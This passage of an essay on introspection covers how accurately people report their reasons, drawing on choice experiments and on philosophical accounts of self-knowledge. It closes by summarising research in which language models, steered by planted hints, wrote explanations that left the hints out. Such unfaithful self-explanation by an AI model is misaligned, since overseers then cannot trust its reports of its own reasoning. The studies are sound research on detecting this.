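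That is true of the surname, but when we ask for someone's grounds, an intermediate result may be just what we want. Ruth's neighbour wanted to know what she had based her conclusion on. If she says that she thought of the rain and concluded that the streets were wet, she answers his question without describing what happened in her brain between the two thoughts. She can do this without any access to processes in Nisbett and Wilson's sense.

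### Where the experimenters looked

Nisbett and Wilson say that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also say that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. To show that, researchers would have to interrupt people in the middle of a judgment, warn them to pay attention to it, and perhaps train them in introspection. Wilson later admitted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

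These experiments use such odd cases because, to show that someone has given the wrong reason, an experimenter has to know the right one without relying on what the person says. The easiest way is to plant a cause that the person can't detect or would never think of as a reason. The card trick and the picture of snow are hidden, while the position of a pair of stockings on a table is in plain view but has nothing to do with their quality.

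This makes the mistakes easy to prove, but it means we can't use them to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. When people miss about three-quarters of the switches in a card trick, we learn how well the trick works and how loosely people hold on to a choice between two strangers' faces, but not how often someone in Ruth's position is wrong. She could hear the rain, she thinks it is a good reason to expect wet streets, and it was what convinced her. To test people like her, an experimenter would have to offer them several considerations, each of which they would be happy to cite, and find out independently which ones had influenced them.

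## When do people report correctly what moved them?

Someone choosing a flat usually has several features to consider, such as its size, the rent and the noise from the street, and she would be willing to cite any of them as a reason. If she makes enough such choices, researchers can use a statistical model to work out how much each feature counted and compare the result with what she says.

### Working out the weights

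Suppose that Ruth is looking for a new flat and cares only about size and quiet, each of which we score from 0 to 1. She makes four choices. In every pair, flat A is larger and flat B is quieter. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Pair | A's advantage in size | B's advantage in quiet | Ruth picks | Quiet must count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B | more than 1.33 times as much as size |
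| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A | less than 3 times as much |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B | more than 1.67 times as much |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A | less than 2.5 times as much |

In the first pair, Ruth gives up 0.4 of size to gain 0.3 of quiet, so quiet must matter to her at least 0.4/0.3 times as much as size. Together, the four choices show that it matters between 1.67 and 2.5 times as much. Weights of 1 for quiet and 0.5 for size would fit.

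Real people are less consistent than this, so researchers use a model in which people are more likely to choose the flat they value more, but don't always do so. In a common version, the value V of a flat is 0.5 × size + 1 × quiet, and the probability that Ruth picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B))), where k reflects how consistent she is. If k is 10, she picks B in the third pair about 62% of the time and A in the second about 73% of the time. A computer tries different weights and keeps the ones that make her actual choices most probable.

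A researcher then asks Ruth how much she cared about each feature, on a scale from 0 to 100. If she says 50 for size and 100 for quiet, she is right. If she says 90 for size and 30 for quiet, she is wrong, because someone with those weights would have preferred the larger flat all four times.

Ruth can see the size and quietness of every flat, so she is aware of both considerations. Her answer tests her link awareness, meaning whether she knows how they affected her choices. A real experiment would need more than two features, because the correlation between two stated weights and two recovered ones can only be 1 or −1.

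### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options with nine features. In two of their studies, people made 100 choices between hypothetical homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each feature and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: going by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that mattered, or considering only which option was better on a feature, not by how much.

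For each person, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine recovered ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on one feature, so naming it was enough for a perfect score. Leaving such people out lowers the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

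Experts did not expect the correlation to be so high. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average guess of 0.32.

Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would do well, not even people's own ratings of their self-insight.

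To test whether people were just applying common ideas about what matters in a home or a film, the researchers recruited 421 observers (after exclusions) and matched each with someone who had made the choices. The observers saw all of that person's choices and earned more money for more accurate guesses about the weights. They did fairly well, but the choosers' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is a better comparison than the one in Nisbett and Wilson's paper, where the observers never saw the file and the correlations compared group averages. Observers demographically closer to their chooser did no better than the rest, so the choosers were probably not relying on ideas common among people like themselves.

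However, the weights summarise a hundred choices. *Self-Interpretability* and other work have since applied the same method to language models, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeats the caution that the method measures stable tendencies, not the process behind a single answer. This also applies to people. Ruth might know that she generally gives quiet twice as much weight as size, and still be wrong about why she took a particular flat.

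### Stockbrokers and doctors

Older studies of this kind found much less accurate self-reports. In 1972, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 13 professional stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various factors in selecting stocks. The stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights inferred from the brokers' selections. Participants in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones.

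Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that researchers were often too quick to infer from such results that people lack insight. Before calling an influence unconscious, they say, we need a test of awareness that meets four criteria:

- **Reliability:** things that don't affect the judgment, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the report either.
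- **Relevance:** the questions should concern only information that bears on the judgment.
- **Immediacy:** people should report while they are judging, if this doesn't disturb the judgment, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** people should report under the best conditions for remembering, for example with the same information in front of them as when they judged.

In many of the older studies, judges rated the importance of each factor once, after a long series of cases, whereas the recovered weights drew on every case. This method fails the tests of immediacy and sensitivity. But the people choosing homes also gave their ratings only at the end, and they did well, so timing can't fully explain the older findings. Morris and colleagues blame earlier researchers' assumption that everyone weighs all the features and adds the results. In their own studies, only 40% of people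 did so.

Reports can also disagree with the model when features normally go together. A doctor deciding about hypertension may treat a patient's body weight and blood pressure as interchangeable, because heavy patients tend to have high blood pressure. If a researcher invents patients in whom the two don't go together, the doctor may use one in some cases and the other in the rest. He will then call both very important, while the model will give each only a moderate weight.

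Harries and colleagues gave doctors an easier way to show what they knew about their own prescribing. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each looked at twelve bar charts of recovered weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The doctors can hardly have remembered the individual patients, so they must have known something about their general habits. But a doctor could learn his habits by seeing what he prescribes, as a colleague would, and the study did not compare the doctors with observers.

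Lagnado and colleagues came closer to meeting the criterion of immediacy. People learning to make predictions from several cues rated, after each prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the recovered weights, and giving the ratings did not affect the accuracy of their predictions.

Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. These include Dijksterhuis's experiments on consumer choice, which Rosenthal used to argue that people can think well without awareness. An experiment can show that unconscious thought helps only if people choose better after a distraction than they do after deliberating, and also better than they do when choosing immediately. Newell and Shanks say very few experiments have shown both advantages.

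They also defend the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right. These shoppers may have compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair if it was no worse. But nobody asked them whether they had followed such a rule, so we don't know whether they could have reported it.

Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome the advice about method but think scepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted. The criteria make it harder to show that people are ignorant of an influence, but no harder to show that they have special access to it. Someone can pass a prompt, relevant and sensitive test by making a good guess about herself.

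### Levers and footbridges

Every feature in the table of homes had a label, but people judging a moral case have to pick out what matters for themselves. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested whether people can state the principles that their moral judgments follow.

In one study, 332 people rated how permissible it was for the characters in 32 short stories to cause or allow harm. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar, which saves five people. Three other stories each differ from Evan's in one respect. Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. Frank pushes the man by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, knowing that it will also drop the man in front of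 the boxcar.

People tended to judge actions more harshly than omissions, harm by physical contact more harshly than harm without it, and harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. When someone's ratings fitted one of these principles, the researchers showed her the two stories side by side, reminded her which she had judged more permissible, and asked her to justify the difference.

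| Principle | Gave a sufficient justification | Was unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

A justification counted as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the stories that could explain the person's ratings. In 95% of sufficient justifications, that difference was the one the researchers were testing.

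Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that the 81% may include people who worked out the principle only when they had to justify themselves. They think this usually happened with the contact principle, because many people seemed to follow it but were unwilling to endorse it. One person wrote that they must have been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". We would not expect someone who was simply looking for a good reason to report an influence they didn't approve of. But anyone could have spotted the difference by comparing the two stories.

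A useful control would have been to show the same pairs to people who had made no judgments and tell them which story someone else had judged more harshly. If 81% of them could name the difference between acting and not acting, but only 32% could name the difference between a means and a side effect, the percentages would reflect how obvious each difference is rather than how well people know themselves.

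The low figure for the third principle also doesn't show that people didn't know their reasons for each judgment. A woman might condemn Evan because he used the man to stop the boxcar, and say so if asked about Evan alone, but be unable to explain why she judged him more harshly than Dennis. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that two of these distinctions, between acting and omitting and between means and side effects, influence moral judgments by changing how people represent the non-moral facts. If so, a person may know which facts moved her without having any principle in mind.

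### Thinking aloud and explaining

The woman's difficulty would be an example of a more general one. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between saying what one is thinking during a task and explaining afterwards why one did it that way. Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 6 aloud: "ten sixes are sixty, seven sixes are forty-two, a hundred and two." She puts into words what she is already attending to. If we later ask why she split 17 into ten and seven, she may have to think of a reason that never crossed her mind during the sum.

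Ericsson and Simon held that thinking aloud may slow people down but mostly leaves the course of their thinking unchanged. Explaining their thoughts takes extra thinking and can change how they do the task. When a task lasts only a few seconds, people can also report their thoughts quite accurately just after finishing, because what they attended to is still in memory. After a longer delay, they are more likely to fill gaps with general ideas about why people do such things.

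This fits the usual view of what people can introspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about current or very recent mental states and processes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can introspect some intermediate stages of simple decisions, such as rehearsing something in memory. So we should expect better reports when reasoning has explicit steps, as in mental arithmetic, than when an answer simply comes to mind.

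Recency seems to matter more for single decisions than for habits. The doctors recognised their own prescribing habits after ten months, but people in the Lund photograph experiments lost track within seconds of which face they had chosen.

Reports are also more accurate when the cause seems like a good reason. Traffic noise is a good reason to reject a home, and nobody is embarrassed to mention it. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) examined more delicate motives. Its five experiments, with 2,191 people, compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with what they chose. Their reports were more accurate than observers' inferences, but people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misstate how much they cared about others. The manager who disliked the candidate's accent might be similar. If he made a hundred choices between candidates,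 we could use a model to estimate the weight he gave to accents, and we would expect him to understate it even if he reported the weight he gave to publications quite accurately.

### Would it help to pay attention?

If people can report only what they attend to, perhaps they could report more by attending to their own thinking. In a well-known experiment, people busy with another task failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss many of their own mental processes in the same way. Someone who judges that murder is common because examples come easily to mind might learn to notice that she is relying on that ease, though Morris doesn't expect anyone to become aware of how the brain computes depth.

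Many therapists and meditation teachers already assume something like this. The experimental evidence is indirect. Implicit attitudes are likes and dislikes that psychologists traditionally thought influence people without their awareness. In one study, people whom researchers prompted to attend to their implicit attitudes could then report them accurately, judging by a later test. People who went through a guided interview about their experience were less prone to choice blindness. But the interviews may only have helped them remember the face they chose, and Morris himself calls such evidence suggestive at best.

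As a direct test, he proposes training people to attend to a process they normally can't report, such as coming to like something merely because it is familiar, and then checking whether their reports improve. The researchers would also have to show that the training had not just given people a better theory of themselves. The research plan *Self-reflective accuracy across subclinical dimensions of psychopathology* would add the comparison of stated and recovered weights to a trial of mindfulness training for heavy drinkers.

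The studies of homes and films can't settle whether attention helps. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, so there was no comparison group without this instruction.

### What did the choosers know that the observers didn't?

Morris and colleagues think the choosers' advantage probably came from introspection, though they accept that their data don't rule out other explanations, such as people relying on memories of past choices or on theories about themselves. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than others, which counts against these two alternatives.

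But Ruth could also consult her present preferences. If someone asks how much quiet mattered, she might imagine a flat above a busy road and notice how much she dislikes the idea. Her answer will be right if the same preferences guided her choices, although she has thought only about flats. This method is close to the transparency method, and an observer can't use it because his preferences are different. It would also explain why participants' reports in the 2023 experiments changed when the researchers shifted the participants' preferences.

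This explanation works less well for the shortcuts. Ruth can't find out by imagining a noisy flat whether she went by one feature or several. The choosers were again more accurate than the observers, though fewer than half of the choosers got their method entirely right.

She could learn about her shortcuts by remembering what she had attended to. If she looked at the line about traffic every time and barely glanced at the kitchen, she may remember this, while the observer never saw where she looked. Such a memory would give her a kind of privileged access, but only to what she was attending to, not to what moved her. The two usually match, because people mostly look at the features they are using.

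An experimenter could separate them by printing one feature in red. If people looked at it more and then overstated its weight, they would be going by their memory of what they attended to. The experimenter could also give the observers a recording of the chooser's eye movements. If the observers then did as well as the choosers, we wouldn't need to suppose that the choosers had a record of how each feature affected them. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues that change how people choose, then asking them how their choices changed. If people have a mechanism that records what influenced them, they should be able to report such a change even when they can't remember looking at anything differently.

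## Do people learn their own reasons by interpreting themselves?

If an observer could see where Ruth looked, he might describe her choices nearly as well as she can. Perhaps she learns about herself the same way he learns about her, but has more evidence. Peter Carruthers thinks this is how people know nearly all their own attitudes, including their judgments and decisions.

Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, sets out the version of the theory that Carruthers published in 2011. Carruthers starts from mindreading, the ordinary ability to work out what other people believe and want, and holds that a single faculty deals with other people's minds and with one's own. When Ruth wonders what her neighbour thinks, the faculty uses his behaviour and circumstances. When she wonders what she herself thinks, it can also use her feelings, her mental images and her inner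 speech, the words she says silently to herself. But it has no access to the attitudes themselves. Carruthers makes exceptions for judgments that are part of a perception, such as hearing a noise as rain, and for desires and emotions tied to the immediate situation.

The restriction comes from global workspace theory, which says that specialised systems for perception, memory and decision share information by broadcasting it across a common workspace in the brain. Carruthers argues that all the evidence for broadcasting concerns sensory information and the concepts attached to it. A judgment can therefore reach the mindreading faculty only indirectly, for example by causing a sentence of inner speech.

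### From an inner sentence to a reason

Applied to Ruth's answer to her neighbour, the account would go roughly like this.

1. His question makes her think about the streets. Her belief that it rained leads her to say to herself "it rained last night", and perhaps to remember the sound on the roof.
2. The mindreading faculty receives the sentence and the remembered sound, along with what Ruth can see and hear, such as the boots in her hand.
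3. The faculty classifies the sentence. People also say things to themselves when they are supposing something or remembering a line from a song, but nothing here suggests that, so the result is "I believe that it rained".
4. It reaches "I believe that the streets are wet" in the same way.
5. It then connects the two. The thoughts came close together, and people who know that it has rained usually conclude that the streets are wet. The result is "I believe that the streets are wet because it rained".
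6. Ruth tells her neighbour that it rained.

The third step matters because Carruthers denies that the inner sentence is a judgment. A judgment settles a question and can lead directly to action, but you can say "it will rain today" to yourself without believing it and leave your umbrella at home. So even a clear sentence of inner speech is only evidence of what you think.

Ruth gets her premise awareness from the third step and her link awareness from the fifth. This explains quite well the mistake she made as she reached for her boots. If her idle thought about passing cars was the last thing in her mind before she noticed her conclusion, it would have been a sensible guess at her reason.

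Interpreting oneself doesn't feel like guessing. Carruthers says the process is fast and unconscious, much as people hear what someone means without noticing that they have interpreted the sounds. He also thinks that the mindreading faculty relies on a simplified picture of the mind, in which people always know what they are thinking. That picture saves effort, because we can try to understand someone without also asking whether she is right about her own thoughts. But it leads people to take their self-interpretations for direct knowledge.

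### Mistakes that an onlooker would make

A monitor that sometimes fails could also explain why people are sometimes wrong about themselves. Carruthers replies that only his account predicts when they will be wrong. On his account, people should misread themselves when the available evidence would also mislead an onlooker. A faulty monitor might instead fail at random, or leave people with nothing to report.

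He cites many experiments in support. In one, people chose which index finger to move while magnetic stimulation of the brain biased them towards one hand, and they still took the movement to be their own decision. In another, people nodded or shook their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test headphones, and the head movements affected the attitudes they reported afterwards.

The social psychologist Daryl Bem had earlier interpreted a classic experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith along similar lines. Sixty students did long, repetitive tasks. Some then received $1 to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable, others received $20 to say the same, and a control group said nothing. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those who received $20, whose ratings were about the same as the control group's. According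 to Bem, the students explained their own statements as an onlooker would. A $20 payment was enough to explain why someone would call the tasks enjoyable, but $1 wasn't, so the students who received $1 concluded that they must have enjoyed the tasks.

However, the nodding and the payment may have changed what people thought, not only what they believed they thought. Festinger's explanation was that the students who received $1 felt uncomfortable about having said something untrue for so little money, and came to like the tasks more to reduce the discomfort. If so, their reports were accurate. The magnetic stimulation result is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that people can wrongly believe they made a decision, not that they misidentify their reasons for one.

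The studies of homes and films also complicate Carruthers's prediction. The choosers described themselves more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices. Carruthers can reply that the choosers had also heard their own inner speech and felt their own reactions. That is reasonable, but each extra source of evidence makes it harder to say which cases should mislead both the chooser and the observer. A proper test would have to give the observer all the evidence that the mindreading faculty is supposed to use.

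### Four ways to connect self-knowledge and mindreading

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers compares four models of how self-knowledge relates to mindreading. The models differ in what they imply about brain damage and developmental disorders.

On the first view, which Nichols and Stich defend, knowing one's own mind and understanding other people's depend on separate mechanisms, so a person could lose either ability and keep the other. On the second view, one faculty serves both abilities, but it receives information about other people through perception and about oneself through a direct inner channel. Damage to the faculty would affect both abilities, while damage to the inner channel would impair only self-knowledge. On the third view, associated with Alvin Goldman, self-knowledge comes first. People understand someone else by imagining themselves in that person's position, noticing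 what they would then think, and attributing that thought to the person. Someone who couldn't detect her own mental states would therefore also be bad at understanding other people's.

Carruthers defends the fourth account, on which mindreading comes first and self-knowledge results from directing it at oneself. If he is right, nobody with poor mindreading should have normal knowledge of their own attitudes. Nor should anyone with good mindreading lose self-knowledge, unless something has distorted their inner speech or other evidence about themselves.

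Nichols and Stich think that patients with schizophrenia who experience their own thoughts or actions as alien have good mindreading and a damaged monitor. Carruthers explains the symptoms differently. The brain normally predicts how a movement will feel and compares the prediction with what happens. If the comparison goes wrong, a patient's own movement may feel as though someone else had made it. Her mindreading would then be working normally, but on strange evidence. This would explain the feeling of alien control without assuming a monitor for beliefs, though it less obviously explains alien thoughts.

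The evidence from autism concerns whether people who have trouble with mindreading know their own minds normally. Nichols and Stich relied on three adults with Asperger syndrome who could describe their experience when a beeper sounded. Carruthers replies that such adults often have considerable mindreading ability, and that these three mostly reported imagery, which his account allows people to know directly.

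He also appeals to a study in which children fired a toy ray gun at canisters, some of which contained prizes. The children said beforehand which canister they were aiming at, but the experimenters secretly controlled which one fell. When the wrong canister fell and contained a prize, autistic children were more likely than other children with learning difficulties to say that they had meant to hit it. James Russell and Elisabeth Hill later failed to find this difference. Even if the difference is real, the children had to remember an intention and resist claiming a success, so their mistakes could have several causes.

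The clinical evidence doesn't seem strong enough for us to choose between the models. It is also almost entirely about intentions, experiences and thoughts, so we would learn little about reasons from it even if the models' defenders agreed on it.

### Evidence about oneself

One can think that self-knowledge rests on evidence without accepting Carruthers's psychology. Quassim Cassam's *Self-Knowledge and Inference* (2014) defends inferentialism, the view that inference is a key source of people's knowledge of their own standing attitudes. Standing attitudes are those, such as beliefs and desires, that a person keeps even when asleep. The inference need not be conscious, and its evidence can include judgments, dreams and passing feelings as well as behaviour. Cassam allows that people may know their conscious judgments without inference, which Carruthers denies.

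Cassam takes his main example from Krista Lawlor. Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another child. While putting away her son's outgrown clothes, she finds herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn, and she feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tries saying "I want another child", feels settled, and concludes that she does. In a more trivial case, a man orders a glass of champagne and realises as he says it that he wants a vodka martini instead.

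Katherine's friend Melissa can't feel what Katherine feels, so she has to rely on what Katherine does and says. But if Katherine told her about the clothes and the envy, Melissa could draw the same conclusion. Cassam concludes that the two women have different evidence but the same kind of knowledge.

Richard Moran would object that Katherine knows her desire only as a biographer might. Cassam replies that she can learn of it from her own feelings and still regard it as fully hers. A desire she ascribed to herself only because she thought she *ought* to want a child might feel much more alien.

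This reply also works for reasons. Ruth can stand behind her answer even if she inferred that she was going by the rain. The manager who discovers that he was going by a candidate's accent cannot do the same, because he thinks the accent is a bad reason. He would feel the same way if he had learned about it from a perfect monitor.

Cassam replies less successfully to the idea that people know their attitudes because they make up their own minds. He imagines someone whose job is to make model Buckingham Palaces with 27 windows each. She may have miscounted, so if she knows without looking that a model has 27 windows, it is because she knows how many it should have and knows that her models usually come out as planned. But a model palace is separate from the work of making it. For Marcus, Ruth's awareness that she is concluding something is part of concluding it, so she has no separate product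 to be wrong about in this way. Cassam acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

His most general argument is by elimination. Following Boghossian, he says that knowledge of one's own attitudes must rest on inference, inner observation or nothing, and he rejects the last two. If it rested on nothing, he thinks, it would be trivial, like knowing that I am here now, and people could hardly be wrong about themselves as often as they are. Roessler would deny that self-knowledge without a basis is trivial, since it still depends on a capacity that can fail.

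The example of Katherine is more convincing than this argument, but she didn't know her own mind and had to find out. Cassam says that people also make an inference in easier cases, but it is less obvious. That is possible, but the ease of those cases is not evidence that they involve an inference.

### A monitor for states, interpretation for causes

A monitoring theorist can accept much of this by holding, as Nichols and Stich do, that people detect their beliefs with a monitor but work out the causes of those beliefs by interpreting themselves. This view fits the experiments in which people were aware of a hint or a word but not of its effect.

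Carruthers objects that people also make mistakes about the attitudes themselves. In the Lund experiments, for instance, people claimed to prefer a face they had just turned down. He adds that people can't tell from the inside which route they are using. Since everyone agrees that people have a mindreading faculty, he sees no reason to add a monitor that only does what the faculty can already do.

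But people in the Lund experiments had failed to remember their choice, and a monitor for present beliefs would not have helped them remember it. The appeal to simplicity is fair, but it would be weak if people turned out to know things about their beliefs that they could not have learned from inner speech, images or behaviour.

The two-route theorist and Carruthers agree that people have to interpret themselves to know their reasons, but disagree about what evidence people have. Suppose Ruth drew her conclusion from a belief that never surfaced in words, in an image or in anything she did. A monitor would make that belief available to her when she looked for an explanation. Otherwise, she would be no better able than her neighbour to explain her conclusion.

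In a bolder version of the two-route reply, a monitor records inferences as well, and people interpret themselves only when the record is missing. This version can explain almost any mixture of right and wrong answers, so its defenders need to specify in advance when the record will be missing. Delay and distraction are obvious possible causes. If only these made people wrong about simple inferences, that would support this version.

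### Must the answer be an inference?

Ryan Cox disagrees with both sides about reasons. In *Knowing why* (2018), he argues that Nisbett and Wilson overlooked another explanation for their findings, which therefore don't show that people explain their own attitudes by inference. In his earlier thesis, *Knowing Why* (2016), he proposes that people find out why they do or believe something by settling a related practical question about the action or attitude. He claims this accounts better than inference does for the observed similarities between how people explain themselves and how they explain others.

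For example, suppose a shopper answers "why do you prefer these stockings?" by deciding what makes them better. She says the knit is finer. An observer asked why the shopper prefers them would naturally give the same answer. Their agreement would show only that they have similar views about stockings, not that either has applied a theory about what influences shoppers.

In his thesis, Cox also replies to arguments by elimination like Cassam's. He argues that a belief about one's own attitudes can be rational without being based on sufficient reasons. If he is right, the choice between "inference or nothing" gives us less reason to accept inference.

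This criticism of the step from "people agree with observers" to "people infer" seems right, but it doesn't make people's answers more likely to be true. The manager, for instance, would still cite the publication list.

The philosopher Constantine Sandis also thinks psychologists have claimed too much. He denies that they have shown everyday talk about reasons to be systematically confused, and points out that much moral and legal judgment depends on such talk.

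### Why not say "I don't know"?

If people interpret themselves as they interpret others, they should be equally ready to credit both with reasons. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that they are not. When Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson asked people to explain what happened in a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent, the people involved cited more reasons for their own behaviour than outsiders did, and outsiders cited more mere causes.

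Pronin and colleagues told pairs of people that one had scored above average on a test of social intelligence and the other below. Those given the higher score rated the test more favorably. The researchers then described people's tendency to judge a test by how well they did on it, and participants saw this tendency more readily in their partner than in themselves.

An inferentialist might explain the difference by the extra evidence that people have about themselves. But in Pronin's work on the introspection illusion, people who read what their partner had been thinking hardly changed their view of how biased the partner was. Keeling adds that some of the extra evidence should make people doubt that they had a reason. For example, a shopper can see that the stockings look alike, and may not remember comparing them.

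Keeling's own explanation is that people have an obligation to know the reasons for their attitudes, and want to have met it. Suppose you have recently come to believe that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, and someone asks why. If you said "no reason", or described how your visual system had processed patterns on a screen, she would think that something had gone wrong. The desire to have met this obligation leads people to make too much of any sign that they had a reason, and to overlook signs that they didn't. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that people do this even when told that nobody will read the reasons they write down.

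This is a good explanation of why people so rarely say "I don't know". Keeling accepts that nobody has directly tested whether people wrongly credit themselves with reasons for their *attitudes* more than they do other people. She also accepts that an interpretive account could include the wish to have met the obligation as a source of distortion.

Keeling goes further and suggests that if people generally think they have this obligation, they probably do, and that this supports the view that they know their reasons in a distinctive way. This step is weaker, because Carruthers could say that people expect one another to know their reasons because mindreading treats minds as transparent to themselves. The expectation would then be as widespread as she thinks but would not be evidence that people can meet it.

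### Are there conscious judgments?

Carruthers argues that, if his view is right, there are no conscious judgments or decisions. On most higher-order theories, a judgment is conscious only if the person is aware of it without interpreting herself, and on his view she never is. Rosenthal requires only that the awareness not *seem* to come from inference. Carruthers finds this hard to accept, because someone could then have a conscious pain by unconsciously inferring from her behaviour that she was in pain. On the global workspace theory, a judgment is conscious only if the workspace broadcasts it. Carruthers argues that the mindreading faculty would then have direct access to the judgment, which he thinks it lacks.

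Peters accepts the interpretive account for the sake of argument but denies that this follows. A person can have access to a judgment without knowing she has it, because knowing that requires classifying it as a judgment. She might be aware of it only as "that", as when someone notices something without knowing what it is. And the mindreading faculty may use only some of what the workspace broadcasts. Carruthers himself thinks it evolved to interpret behaviour, speech and imagery, so it may not take in judgments even when other systems do.

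Carruthers replies that attitudes affect one another only through images and inner speech, which mindreading has to classify before they can function as beliefs. Peters finds this implausible and thinks research on autism counts against it. If reasoning depended on mindreading in this way, people who find mindreading difficult would presumably have trouble with inference too.

If Peters is right, Ruth could consciously reason from the rain to the wet streets and still have to interpret herself to say that she had. But being aware of a judgment merely as "that" wouldn't tell her which other judgment it came from.

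### What each account predicts

In the table, a hidden cause is an influence that the person does not recognise or would not accept as a reason.

| Account | Hidden causes | Accurate reports | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with a record of inferences | Reported if they worked through an inference, even if the person disapproves | Better than an onlooker's, until delay or distraction spoils the record | Gaps and mix-ups, with no preference for good reasons |
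| Monitoring of beliefs only | Missed | When the person's beliefs make the right explanation obvious | Plausible explanations that fit her beliefs |
| Transparency | Missed | When a good reason moved her and comes easily to mind | Reasons she approves of |
| Self-conscious inference | Missed, since she did not infer anything from them | Nearly always, at the moment of inferring | Only if she made no inference, or has forgotten or misdescribed it |
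| Feeling | Missed | Only if something else identifies her grounds | Reasons from which the conclusion follows smoothly |
| Interpretive | Missed, unless her evidence happens to reveal them | When her evidence and her ideas about people are good | The mistakes an onlooker with the same evidence would make |

Nearly every account predicts that people will miss hidden causes, so the stocking experiment does little to decide between them.

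The transparency and interpretive accounts both predict that people who are wrong about their reasons will usually name respectable ones, because the reasons people approve of are usually also the ones they expect others to act on. The accounts make different predictions about familiar biases. If a manager knows that accents sway interviewers, the interpretive account predicts that he will suspect himself of this bias as he would a colleague, while the transparency account predicts that he won't, because he is only looking for good reasons. Pronin's results favour the transparency account here, unless a wish to think well of oneself distorts the interpretation.

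The interpretive account and the view that people monitor only their beliefs predict the same mistakes about how beliefs are linked, except when one of the relevant beliefs has left no trace in speech, imagery or behaviour. The self-conscious view and the view that people keep a record of their inferences both predict that people will be right about an easy inference they have just made. They differ in that a record could break down while the person went on reasoning normally.

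## Do language models' explanations match what drives their answers?

Suppose the research institute replaces its manager with a language model, which reads the next application and recommends rejecting it. When a colleague asks why, the model replies that the candidate's publication list is thin. As with the manager, the stated reason may be a good one but not what produced the recommendation.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the network calculates the answer partly from that reasoning, though it might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it had written. The network produces a self-explanation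 in the same way. If the colleague asks for one after the recommendation, the network calculates it from the application, the recommendation and his question, all of which he could read too.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. A thin publication list is a plausible reason to reject a researcher. If a model instead rejected her because her surname came late in the alphabet, and said so, its explanation would be faithful but not plausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. It also notes that a doctor may reject an explanation of a diagnosis that would convince other people.

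### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting an influence on its answers and checking whether the explanations mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples. In one condition, they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and they wrote reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

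Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They put hints in the prompt and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Both models are now old, and newer ones are harder to test this way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints mislead more capable models less often, which leaves few cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company regretted having no viable tests dedicated to faithfulness.

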